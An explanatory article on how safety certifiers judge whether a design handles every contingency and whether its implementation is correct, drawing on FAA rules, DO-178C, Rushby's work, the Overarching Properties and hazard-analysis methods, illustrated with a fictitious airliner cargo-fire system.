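# What a certification regulator must be convinced of: that a design handles every contingency and that its implementation is correct

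## The two claims a certifier has to accept

Safety certification is the procedure by which a public authority decides whether a system that could kill people may enter service. Airliners, nuclear reactors and railway signals all go through some form of it. The applicant, which is the company seeking approval, must supply evidence, and the certifier, which is the authority or a body acting for it, examines that evidence and decides. The computer scientist John Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, called approval a judgement that a given system, used in a given context, will not pose unacceptable risks. It does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and it applies only to that context. For example, a judgement about an airliner with two trained pilots does not carry over to the same airliner with one.

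Under the United States Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate, its approval of a design, when it finds that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured", performs properly and meets the regulations. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it did so, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA then makes its own finding on compliance. It must also find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category, so an aircraft could in principle meet every specific rule and still be refused a certificate.

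Engineers employed by the applicant but approved by the FAA do much of the day-to-day checking of software. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, granted that this looks bad, but gave the argument that these engineers may know the system better than any outsider and that the arrangement lets the FAA put more people on the work.

In every industry, certification rests on claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The claims state which harms are at issue and how much risk is tolerable. The evidence consists of results from analyses, reviews and tests, and sometimes facts about how the developers worked. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. In *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel stays intact, and so holds back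 its fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Suppose the applicant offers a calculation of fuel temperatures as evidence. Even a good calculation supports the claim only if the applicant also argues that it covers the worst anticipated fault, that fuel survives at those temperatures, and that the computer code used is reliable in that range.

### The design claim and the implementation claim

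The required claims are much the same everywhere. For the first, Rushby (2007) says in *Just-in-Time Certification* that people must anticipate all the circumstances that can arise between a system and its environment, and show that none poses an unacceptable risk. He compares this with formal verification, which applies mathematical proof to programs and designs. In formal verification, the analyst considers every state a system can reach and shows that none violates a stated property.

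Analysts do this work on design documents, which usually describe the system at a fairly high level, so somebody must also show that the detailed design and the finished product match what the analysts examined and add no new risks. In 2011 Rushby joined the two parts. The argument must consider all circumstances of operation, including faults in the system's own components and bad behaviour by its surroundings, and must show that the design stays safe in them and that the developers implemented it correctly. The design claim is that the system as designed stays acceptably safe in every contingency, meaning any circumstance it may meet in use. The implementation claim is that the built system, including its code, does what the analysed design prescribes.

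The implementation claim can be true even when the design claim is false. Suppose the design for a supermarket's automatic door calls for one light beam across the doorway at waist height, and for the door to reopen whenever something breaks the beam. The builders follow the design exactly, and the finished door passes every test against its written description. Then the door closes on a two-year-old who walks under the beam, because the design didn't account for people that short.

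Now suppose a better design, with beams at three heights and an analysis that covers small children, power cuts and dirty sensors. A programmer makes a mistake, and the software ignores the lowest beam. The door closes on the same child, this time because of a faulty implementation of a sound design. Comparing the door with its drawings would reveal the programmer's mistake, but the same check on the first door would not reveal its missing beams, because that door's drawings lack them too.

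The FAA's written procedures separate the two claims. The type design consists mainly of the drawings and specifications that define the product. Under the eCFR rules, an applicant must inspect and test whether the aircraft meets the airworthiness requirements and, separately, whether materials, parts and manufacturing processes conform to the type design. Later approvals cover production and the individual aircraft, which must conform to its approved design and be in a condition for safe operation.

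Safety does not require an implementation to match its specification exactly, since some deviations create no danger. Rushby suggested in 2007 that applicants might aim to show that an implementation is safe with respect to its specification, meaning that it adds no new hazards, rather than correct in every detail. He expected this to be both simpler and more useful. In 2011, the objectives in the aircraft software guidelines he described still all concerned correctness.

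### What "every contingency" can mean

Nobody can list every event a system might face. A controller with sixty on-off inputs has 2⁶⁰ combinations of them, about 10¹⁸, and testing each one once at a million tests a second would take more than 36,000 years. This count excludes the order in which the inputs change, the weather and what people do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes, acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impractical because of the number of tests, or impossible because nobody can determine all the states.

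Analysts therefore reason about groups of similar circumstances. The most important grouping is the hazard, a state of the system that could lead to harm. For the door, whether somebody gets hurt depends on the person's age, balance, clothing and position. The hazard "door closing with something in its path" covers every case in which somebody is hurt, and many harmless ones. Rushby pointed out that this broader class is likely to be easier to search for than the precise circumstances that end in injury. If the design prevents the hazard, the analyst doesn't need to know what would have happened next.

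Grouping contingencies is only as reliable as the assumption that the members of each group are alike. An analyst who takes "something in the door's path" to mean something that breaks a light beam misses the case of a dog on one side of the door and its owner on the other, because the dog's lead is too thin to register. The usual methods of hazard analysis, which people mostly apply by hand, explore only some of the paths into a hazardous state.

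Remedies also add new circumstances to consider. In Rushby's example, designers can address the hazard of fire in an airliner's cargo hold with an automatic system that detects and suppresses fires. They must then consider what could stop that system from working and what new dangers it brings to the aircraft. Developers therefore have to revise the design and the safety argument together.

Certifiers also limit which contingencies an applicant must consider. The FAA expects applicants to consider the full normal operating envelope, abnormal and emergency procedures, and outside conditions such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation, but only up to a severity established by certification standards and precedent. Its definition of an external event excludes sabotage. Applicants must consider the mistakes that crews and maintenance staff can reasonably be expected to make, though the FAA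 does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to them. ONR similarly asks for a "complete" case, one that covers all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards, including shutdown and planned maintenance. So a certifier who accepts the design claim accepts it for a finite set of classes within agreed limits, which is narrower than "every contingency" suggests.

### Severity classes and tolerated rates

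Once analysts know what could go wrong, they write requirements. A requirement is a written statement of what a system or component must do that someone can check it against, for example "the door shall begin to reopen within 0.2 seconds of any beam breaking". How much effort to spend on a requirement depends on what happens if the system does not meet it, and aviation has its own vocabulary for this.

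The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops working or does the wrong thing. Doing the wrong thing is often worse, as when a shop door closes unprompted and injures a customer instead of just sticking open. An error is a mistake by the crew, maintenance staff or the developers who wrote the requirements, drew up the design or implemented it. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it, taking account of the phase of flight and outside conditions. For example, dozens of different faults might show both pilots a false airspeed, but they all make up one failure condition, whose severity depends on its effect on the flight.

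The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and tolerates each less often as the harm grows:

| Class | Typical effect | Tolerated likelihood | Rate per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable: not expected in the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | 10⁻⁷ or less |
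| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possibly injuries | Remote: several times in the life of a number of aeroplanes of the type | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable: may happen to each aeroplane | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |

The rate is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is predicted to occur over the life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours they are expected to fly. In a fleet that will fly 50 million hours, a condition with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would be expected to occur about five times. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number is 0.05, or roughly a one in twenty chance that the condition occurs at all. Engineers derived the 10⁻⁹ figure from assumptions about fleet hours and past accident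 rates.

These numbers appear in FAA guidance, not in the binding text. That text, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised, requires a catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, a hazardous one extremely remote, and a major one remote. The guidance offers the numbers as aids to engineering judgement and allows some slack, so a result within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ can still pass. Meeting the numbers provides some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

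No single failure may produce a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane in which one failure could go undetected until a second failure combined with it to cause a catastrophe. The revised rule treats this combination as a separate class. The applicant must show that further fault tolerance is impractical, that the remaining chance of catastrophe is remote once the hidden failure is present, and that the probabilities of the hidden failures add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. The general safety criteria dated from 1970, so the finite set of classes had lacked this one for decades.

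Other industries express reliability targets differently. For the main protection system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when called upon, Rushby cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. He also separates the likelihood of failure from how far anyone should trust the process that is supposed to guarantee it. One could be 95 per cent confident, or only 60 per cent, that the system meets its target. Certification regimes generally set the target without stating how confident the certifier has to be.

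### Approval by standard and approval by safety case

Certifiers organise the claims, evidence and argument in different ways. Under the standards-based approach, the applicant follows published guidelines that specify the processes to use, the documents to write, and the reviews and tests to carry out. Some standards prescribe methods, while others set objectives and leave the methods open. In both cases, the regulations usually set the claims and the applicant's documents supply the evidence. According to Rushby, the committees that write the standards in effect construct a generic argument for a whole class of systems while they debate what evidence to require, but they generally do not record it.

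A standard's strength is that it draws on the experience of people who have seen many systems succeed and fail. They set a minimum, and a developer who follows their recommendations on a familiar kind of system is very likely to produce an adequately safe one. Its weakness is that it leaves out the argument for its requirements. If the standard fits a particular system badly, nobody may notice, because the evidence only has to satisfy the standard. For example, Rushby describes a demanding test that aircraft guidelines require for the most critical software. It is unclear whether the test is meant to exercise the code thoroughly, force developers to write detailed requirements, or reveal unintended functions, so someone who proposes a substitute cannot easily tell what it has to achieve.

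The alternative is a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The applicant writes it for the specific system, and the certifier evaluates it. The approach began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters, and British nuclear sites use it today. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds the operator responsible for the case and does not prescribe a notation or layout. Its inspectors are expected to ask whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety.

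The advantage of a safety case is that it can be tailored to the system. The applicant can focus effort where that system is dangerous, use new methods where they help, and state the assumptions on which the conclusion depends. Rushby writes the ideal form as a theorem, A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, which means that under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system or design S satisfies the claim R. Because the assumptions are explicit, a reviewer can ask what would make each one false and what would follow if it were.

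The argument is one organisation's own work, without the collective scrutiny that a standard receives, and it can become mere paperwork. An independent review found the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006, to be worthless. In 2026 the British nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two of its guides with a single new one. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026) gives the aim as a return to practical documents that operators use to run their sites safely, rather than ones produced mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

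Civil aviation is usually counted on the standards side, which is right for its software but only partly right for the whole aircraft. At the aircraft level, engineers identify hazards, trace them down into subsystems and justify the design against them. Rushby thought this process already had much in common with a safety case, even if nobody in the industry described it that way. At the software level, developers follow guidelines such as DO-178 and provide evidence that the software matches its requirements.

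## Where design analysis ends and implementation analysis begins

Aircraft safety analysts and software developers both use the list of requirements that a piece of software has to satisfy. Analysts use it to argue that the aircraft will be safe if every part meets its requirements, and developers use it to show that their part does. Rushby's example of a fire in an airliner's cargo hold shows how a project produces that list. The rules below are real, but the fire system's details and failure rates are fictitious.

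### From a fire in the hold to a line of code

The governing rule on equipment and systems is section 25.1309 in both the US regulations (14 CFR part 25) and CS-25, the certification specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA added criteria for hidden failures in January 2020. The FAA followed with a revision that took effect on 26 September 2024 and brought its text close to EASA's, though some differences remain. A manufacturer seeking approval from both authorities must meet both texts or obtain an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety.

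Analysts begin by listing what the aircraft does and asking what would happen if each function failed or went wrong. This is called a functional hazard assessment, and ARP4761A, guidelines from the standards body SAE, describes how to do it. The FAA expects the assessment early in a project because it sets the safety objectives that the design must meet. FAA guidance counts a baggage fire as an external event, since it does not start in the aeroplane's own equipment. The failure condition is therefore an uncontrolled fire in the hold, which the analysts class as catastrophic.

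Engineers respond to the risk of cargo fire with an automatic system made up of three smoke detectors, a controller computer, and a valve on a bottle of extinguishing gas. The FAA gives cargo fire as an example of an event that a system protects against, and expects such a system's reliability to suit the failure condition. If a fire breaks out once in 10 million flight hours and the system fails in one fire out of 100, an uncontrolled fire happens once in a billion hours (10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹). That is about the rate the guidance tolerates for a catastrophic failure condition.

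The system can create failure conditions itself. If it releases the gas when there is no fire, the hold has no protection for the rest of the flight. On the ground, the same fault could suffocate someone loading bags, and the FAA wants applicants to consider dangers to ground crew, including bad air. Losing the fire warning in the cockpit is a separate failure condition, which applicants should class as major unless they can show otherwise. A valve could also stick without anyone noticing. The rule requires applicants to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and otherwise to limit how long they last. One method the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1000, so a valve that sticks once in 100,000 hours needs a check at least every 100 hours.

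The results of this analysis become system requirements. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers this stage, including validating the requirements (checking that they are the right ones) and verifying that the implementation meets them. For the fire system, one requirement might be to open the valve within ten seconds once at least two of the three detectors report smoke. Analysts are still considering safety here, because a two-out-of-three rule lets the system work when one detector is dead and prevents a single faulty detector from releasing the gas. The engineers then divide the job among the parts. The controller's software must command the valve open within one second once two detectors have reported smoke for three seconds.

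From here on, the work falls under DO-178C, the airborne software guidelines from the standards organisation RTCA. Developers write software requirements, refine them into more detailed ones, write source code and compile it, and show that the result of each step agrees with the result of the step before. For example, a software requirement might be to switch on the valve output when at least two inputs have stayed above 2.5 volts for three seconds.

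| Step | What the applicant produces | Question to answer | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A list of failure conditions and their severity | What could go wrong, and how bad would it be? | 14 CFR 25.1309 and CS 25.1309, with ARP4761A |
| System | A design, and requirements for each part | Would parts that met these requirements make the hazard rare enough? | ARP4754B, with ARP4761A |
| Software requirements | Exact rules for inputs, outputs and timing | Do they agree with the system requirements? | DO-178C |
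| Code | Source code and the executable program | Does the program do what the software requirements prescribe? | DO-178C |

Design analysis ends at the second row and implementation analysis begins at the third. Rushby describes safety analysis as working down through systems and subsystems until it reaches components whose internal design nobody analyses for safety. For those components, developers only have to show that the implementation meets the requirements.

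A programmer might write "more than two" where the requirement has "at least two". The controller then waits for all three detectors, so one dead detector disables the whole system. A review or test against the requirement should catch this. A different mistake is in the requirement itself, where the figure of 2.5 volts is too high because the detectors give a weaker signal in a cold hold. Here the code matches the requirement, so every test that developers derive from the requirement passes.

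### Assurance levels

Valve makers can record how often valves stick as they wear out, but a wrong comparison in a program is present from the first flight, so wear records cannot provide a failure rate for it. An older European rule, *JAR 25.1309 Equipment, systems and installations*, required analysts to consider component failures, damage from outside and crew warnings, but did not mention mistakes in requirements or code. The FAA's 2024 guidance adds errors in requirements, design and implementation. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct such errors.

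An assurance level sets how much of this work a component needs. The level follows from the worst failure condition to which the component could lead, and DO-178 attaches a number of objectives to each level. Rushby gives the counts for DO-178B, the edition of 1992, and DO-178C changed them slightly:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
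| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

A typical objective is that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, or that every requirement is traceable to its code and tests. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must do more of the checks.

The level depends on the design around the software as well as on the hazard. If the controller is the only safeguard against losing the aeroplane to a fire, its software is Level A. Engineers could add a separate mechanical device that releases the gas when the hold gets hot. Under ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of SAE's guidelines, if a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, both could be Level B, or one could be A and the other C. The design analysis therefore determines how much evidence is needed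 to show that the implementation is correct.

The tolerated failure rate falls as the harm grows, but the software guidelines don't tie any level to a measured failure rate. They only require more evidence of correctness at Level A than at Level B. Rushby calls this a conundrum, and his solution is to treat the extra evidence as raising the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault.

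### Derived requirements

Information must also pass from implementation back to design analysis. While designing the software, the developers may decide that the controller should test its detectors once an hour and ignore all three for the 40 seconds the test takes. This is a derived requirement, one that arises during detailed design and does not trace to any higher-level requirement. Holloway (2019) points out in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that the word "derived" confuses newcomers because here it means the opposite of "refined".

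A fire that starts during the test will go unnoticed for up to 40 seconds. Whether that matters depends on how fast a baggage fire grows, which a software developer has no particular reason to know. Developers must therefore send derived requirements back to the safety analysts, who consider the effect on the whole system. Here the analysts might ask that only one detector be off at a time, so that two always remain in service.

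The procedure works only if developers recognise a derived requirement when they write one. The hourly test is easy to recognise as one. But a developer who averages each detector's signal over five readings to smooth out noise also delays the alarm, and may regard the averaging as an ordinary programming choice rather than a derived requirement.

### The two claims as logic

Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, gave this division a logical form. It uses five symbols. R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world. W is the domain knowledge, meaning what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the system. S is the specification, which describes how the system must behave at its boundary with the world. P is the program and M is the machine that runs it. Two entailments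 connect them:

W, S ⊢ R

P, M ⊢ S

The first line means that if the domain assumptions hold, a system that behaves as specified will satisfy the requirement. The second means that the program on its machine behaves as specified. Together they give the result the public cares about, W, P, M ⊢ R, which means that this program, running on this machine in this world, keeps the fire under control.

S may mention only things that the world and the system share. The controller has no access to smoke, only to voltages on its input wires, so S has to be about voltages. R is about fire, so W must connect the two with statements such as "smoke reaches the detectors within a minute" and "a detector in smoke puts out more than 2.5 volts".

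| Symbol | In the fire example | The certifier's question |
|---|---|---|
| R | No fire in the hold spreads or disables the aeroplane | Have the analysts found every hazard, and is this the right thing to require? |
| W | Smoke reaches the detectors, the valve opens when powered, and the gas controls any fire the cargo can produce | Are these assumptions true, and will they stay true in service? |
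| S | When at least two inputs exceed 2.5 volts for three seconds, switch on the valve output | Given W, is this behaviour enough to secure R? |
| P | The controller's program | Does it do what S prescribes, on this machine? |
| M | The processor, its operating software and its wiring | Does the machine run the program as the developers assumed? |

The design claim covers the first three rows, and the implementation claim covers the last two. The voltage mistake is a false statement in W. Every entailment can be valid and the aeroplane still unsafe, because a valid argument guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are true. If an airline starts to carry large lithium batteries, which can keep burning in a gas that smothers burning luggage, W becomes false even though the code hasn't changed.

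Neither entailment shows that R is complete. If nobody thought of the loader who suffocates on the ground, R does not mention him, and a correct proof of everything in the table would leave him unprotected. Contradictory assumptions are also a problem, because anything follows from them. Gunter and colleagues therefore added consistency conditions, which rule out assumptions that cannot all be true.

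The entailments contain no probabilities, but the assumptions can be probabilistic. For example, "at most one detector has failed" belongs to W and holds most of the time, and "the processor is working" belongs to M. The applicant can calculate how often such assumptions fail. Whether P satisfies S is a yes-or-no question, though the certifier can only have some degree of confidence in the answer.

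### The dispute over correctness and safety

Some critics think the line is in the wrong place, or that it lets developers avoid addressing safety altogether. Rushby reports that Conmy, and Amey and Hilton, regard DO-178B as a standard for correct software, not for safe systems. They complain that a developer can state that the whole box has passed its Level A tests, but cannot relate the software to any particular hazard. In many cases, Ankrum and Kromholz found no clear link between the evidence DO-178B requires and the system's requirements.

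According to Rushby (2007), in *Scientific Certification*, requiring the code to match the analysed description exactly is a substitute for a safety analysis of the code itself, which would be far too laborious by hand.

Rushby's alternative, that the implementation need only add no new hazard, can be written with sets. Let B be everything the program can do on its machine, A everything the specification allows, and H everything hazardous. An exact match requires B ⊆ A, so the program never does anything outside the specification. Rushby's proposal amounts to B ∩ H ⊆ A, so anything hazardous the program does was already in the specification, where the analysts could have found it. The first condition implies the second, but not the reverse.

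A controller that should switch on the valve output within half a second but sometimes needs 0.7 seconds fails the exact-match test. If responding within ten seconds is enough to control the fire, though, the delay is harmless and the controller passes Rushby's test. Existing practice already allows some judgement of this kind. An FAA circular covers open problem reports, which record known faults that remain when an applicant seeks approval, and the applicant has to assess how those faults could affect safety.

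The weaker condition requires somebody to know what belongs in H. To call a delay of 0.2 seconds harmless, the person judging the code needs to know how fires grow, how quickly the valve moves and what else the aircraft is doing at the time. Under the present division of labour, software developers don't need this knowledge. A check against a list of hazards will also pass a dangerous deviation that nobody thought to list, even though a check against the specification would expose it. Exact matching therefore offers some protection against gaps in the hazard analysis, which I think is the best reason for keeping it at the highest levels.

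The present practice also has a good safety record. Rushby, writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, knew of no crash in passenger service that had been attributed to a software error. He also credited software with one of the largest recent gains in safety, the systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. He gave several reasons why the approach might work. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons inform the next edition of the guidelines. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, so a single standard suits them well. Only a few companies build their systems, most of these companies have long experience, and the aircraft manufacturers supervise them closely.

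That list is also a warning, because little of it concerns the content of DO-178. Rushby worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software work to firms with no tradition of safety culture and supervising them less closely than before. He concluded that the guidelines seem to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why.

The record also partly supports the critics. According to Rushby, essentially all the flight software failures known at the time began with faulty requirements, and none began with programming errors. He suspected that the faults arose in the step from system requirements to software requirements, which is where the 2.5 volts entered the fire example. DO-178 requires developers to show that the two sets of requirements agree, but people who are thinking about correctness may not notice that a number is unsafe.

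Rushby therefore suggested extending safety analysis slightly, into the top levels of software development, while keeping the checks on code. The avionics company Rockwell Collins had reported benefits from using automated tools to check software requirements against safety properties. Another option is a separate monitor that checks for violations of the system's safety requirements in flight. In the hold, a simple independent circuit could alert the crew whenever two detectors report smoke and the valve stays shut. The crew would then know that the automatic system had failed and could release the gas themselves.

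### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA sponsored a workshop to condense the objectives for aircraft software, hardware and systems into a small set. The result was the Overarching Properties, three properties that together are meant to justify approving a product for use on an aircraft. Holloway, a NASA researcher who took part, describes the version the working group settled on in April 2019.

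The property called intent means that the record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need, including anything required by the safety assessment and the regulations. Correctness means that the implementation agrees with this record under all foreseeable operating conditions, normal and abnormal. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the record has no unacceptable impact. Holloway defines an unacceptable impact as one that compromises the safety assessment.

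Intent and correctness correspond roughly to the design claim and the implementation claim. Innocuity covers a case that the two entailments leave open, in which a program does everything S prescribes but also does things S doesn't mention. For example, the applicant may buy a fire controller that already flies on a cargo aircraft and has a maintenance mode that empties the gas bottle. The passenger airliner doesn't need this mode, and its requirements don't mention it. The controller satisfies correctness because it does everything the record prescribes, but to establish innocuity the applicant must also show that the extra mode cannot empty the bottle in flight.

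Holloway gives two reasons for including the third property. First, developers often reuse items they only partly need, so forbidding everything superfluous would be impractical. Second, the property provides another safeguard for derived requirements, in case safety analysts miss one. In effect, the working group applied a test much like Rushby's "no new hazard" to anything extra, and kept the stricter test of agreement for everything the record requires.

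Holloway acknowledges that the three properties have not been proven sufficient. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had described one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the difficult part of the design claim is in the assumptions. The properties assume that stakeholders know what they need, and they do not cover how the safety assessment is performed. If the assessment overlooks a hazard, the product can match the record, and the record can match everything anyone asked for, but the product can still be dangerous.

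The properties have no official standing, and Holloway's document states that it is not official guidance. They were meant to give applicants another route to approval while leaving DO-178C in place. An applicant could propose DO-178C as the process for showing that a product has the properties. The group first tried to write criteria for judging this, but case studies in 2018 revealed deficiencies in that approach, and it turned to written arguments instead.

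*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) answers five misreadings of the properties. One is that the properties introduce new concepts, and the paper replies that they restate old principles in a new way. Another is that they are too abstract to use, which the paper answers with 14 case studies, including some on small drones, software tools and systems with neural networks. The case studies show that engineers can construct arguments around the properties, but the paper does not report that any authority has granted a certificate on this basis.

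A third misreading is that the properties apply only to aviation, though only a few definitions and conditions mention aircraft. Another is that they fit a checklist style of compliance, in which the applicant and the certifier agree on how to meet objectives already set by a standard. With the properties, the applicant must also propose the objectives and argue that they are the right ones. Finally, some readers equated the properties with qualities such as robustness or reliability. Daw and Holloway treat the degree of robustness a system needs as part of intent, and the tests that demonstrate it as part of correctness.

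### Why the FAA certifies whole aircraft

The FAA issues type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, but not for a fire controller or its software. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, uses Concorde's tyres to explain why. In normal use, tyres carry the aircraft's weight, grip the runway and give off heat after take-off. An engineer could describe these few effects as an interface and examine the tyres separately. But a burst tyre can throw debris through the wing into a fuel tank, and no description of the normal interface would include that. On an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, the same tyre might not pose this hazard.

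Computer scientists can verify a program in pieces by proving that one component works on the assumption that another behaves properly, and then proving the reverse. Rushby argues that verification concerns things working correctly, while certification must also show that they cannot go badly wrong when other things are already going wrong. Failures can spread across the boundaries that designers set between components. In Rushby's later example, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched led to the slats on the front of the wing retracting during take-off. The FAA warns that failure conditions that are minor or major by themselves can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

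Sharing computers makes this harder. In older aircraft each function had its own computer, so a fault in the autopilot could send bad data to other systems but could not stop them from calculating. In newer aircraft, the fire controller's program may share a processor with several others. Rushby proposed three conditions for certifying such programs separately. First, the platform must prevent a faulty program from interfering with the memory or running time of other programs. Second, each program needs stated guarantees for abnormal as well as normal conditions. Third, a failure in one component must never cause a worse failure in the next, or failures could cascade through the aircraft.

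The FAA lets developers reuse the evidence for some reusable software, such as an operating system, from one aircraft project to another. Evidence that an implementation is correct is easier to reuse than evidence that a design handles every contingency. The proof or tests that P on M satisfies S remain valid in another aircraft if the program and the machine are the same. But W may not be true of the other aircraft. The new hold may be larger, with different airflow and different cargo, so the analysts have to establish again that meeting S is enough.

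### Medical devices, road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Medical-device rules mark this boundary with the terms verification and validation. Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. According to Daw and Holloway, the standard requires makers to verify design outputs against design inputs and to validate them against users' needs. For a drug pump, verification would show that it delivers the specified five millilitres an hour, and validation would show that nurses on a busy ward can set the right dose. A companion standard, ISO 14971, covers hazard identification, risk control and the collection of information after sale.

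Carmakers divide the work between two standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electronics malfunction, and covers the work from safety goals down to software tests. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed, for instance when an automatic brake does not react to a cyclist at dusk because its sensors are not good enough for the task. Daw and Holloway assign ISO 21448 to innocuity. By their own definitions it fits intent at least as well, because an inadequate specification is a fault in the record rather than an extra in the implementation. In the United States, no authority has to accept either claim before a car goes on sale, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal standards.

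The EU AI Act of 2024 places most of the burden on the design side. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 15 requires the finished system to perform with suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article requires the provider to show that the system matches an analysed design, and a system that learned its behaviour from data may not have one.

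As of December 2026, the two articles do not yet bind makers of AI used as a safety component in medical devices. The original Act set August 2027 as the date for these products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. For stand-alone uses such as recruitment, the original date was August 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own sectors' laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

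## Hazard analysis as evidence that every contingency was considered

Applicants support the design claim mainly with hazard analysis, a family of methods for working out how a system could cause harm. Different methods start from the system's functions, an accident, a broken part, or a command given at the wrong moment. Manufacturers usually combine several because each one leaves gaps. The cargo-fire system, with its three smoke detectors, controller, valve and bottle of gas, is small enough to try all the methods on. Most of its details and failure rates are fictitious.

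### Functional hazard assessment

Analysts begin with the functional hazard assessment (FHA) described earlier, considering each function in each phase of use. The fire system has to detect smoke, warn the crew and release the gas, and each function can stop working, work late, or operate when it shouldn't. An analyst who considered an unwanted release only in flight would miss that the gas could suffocate a loader on the ground.

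The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the 2024 guidance that sets out the severity classes, also recommends that analysts examine functions together. If the gas isn't released automatically but the warning works, the crew can release it by hand or land quickly, but nobody on board knows about the fire if both functions fail.

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) leaves out dangers unrelated to a function. For example, a bottle of compressed gas can burst even on a flight when nobody needs the gas. The FAA therefore wants applicants to separately examine the equipment itself, such as pressure bottles and chemical containers.

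### Fault trees

With a fault tree, analysts start from one failure condition and work backwards to its causes, which they join with AND and OR:

uncontrolled fire = fire AND (two or more detectors dead OR controller failed OR valve stuck OR bottle empty)

Analysts use the fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the failure condition. This tree has six. Three combine a fire with one other fault, which is a failed controller, a stuck valve or an empty bottle. The other three combine a fire with the failure of a different pair of the three detectors.

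The tree can also be used to estimate how often an uncontrolled fire will occur. For fires in a cargo compartment, the FAA accepts a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, about a third of the invented rate in the earlier example. Suppose that when a fire starts, the chance that the valve is stuck is 10⁻³, that the bottle is empty 10⁻³, that the controller has failed 10⁻⁴, and that any given detector is dead 10⁻³. The chance of two dead detectors is then about 3 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 3 × 10⁻⁶. The system therefore fails in roughly two fires per thousand, so an uncontrolled fire happens about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ times per flight hour, well below 10⁻⁹. The valve and the bottle contribute nearly all of that rate, so a fourth detector would add cost while barely reducing the risk.

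A stuck valve disables the protection by itself. The FAA accepts such a single failure in limited cases, for systems like cargo-fire protection that are needed only when some other event also occurs, provided the failure meets the criteria for a major failure condition. A valve that sticks once in 100,000 hours just about meets those criteria.

The fault tree contains only the causes somebody thought of, for a failure condition somebody had already listed. For example, nothing under "uncontrolled fire" concerns the loader. A simple tree also ignores the order of events. When a system's changes of state are too complicated for a simple tree, the FAA recommends Markov analysis, which models the system's states and the rates at which it moves between them.

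### Failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work in the opposite direction. They list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects of each failure on the whole system. A smoke detector, for example, can go dead, drift, or get stuck reporting smoke. A stuck detector does no immediate harm under the two-out-of-three rule, but one more false report will now release the gas. The engineers have found a way the loader could be killed that the fault tree for uncontrolled fires could not include.

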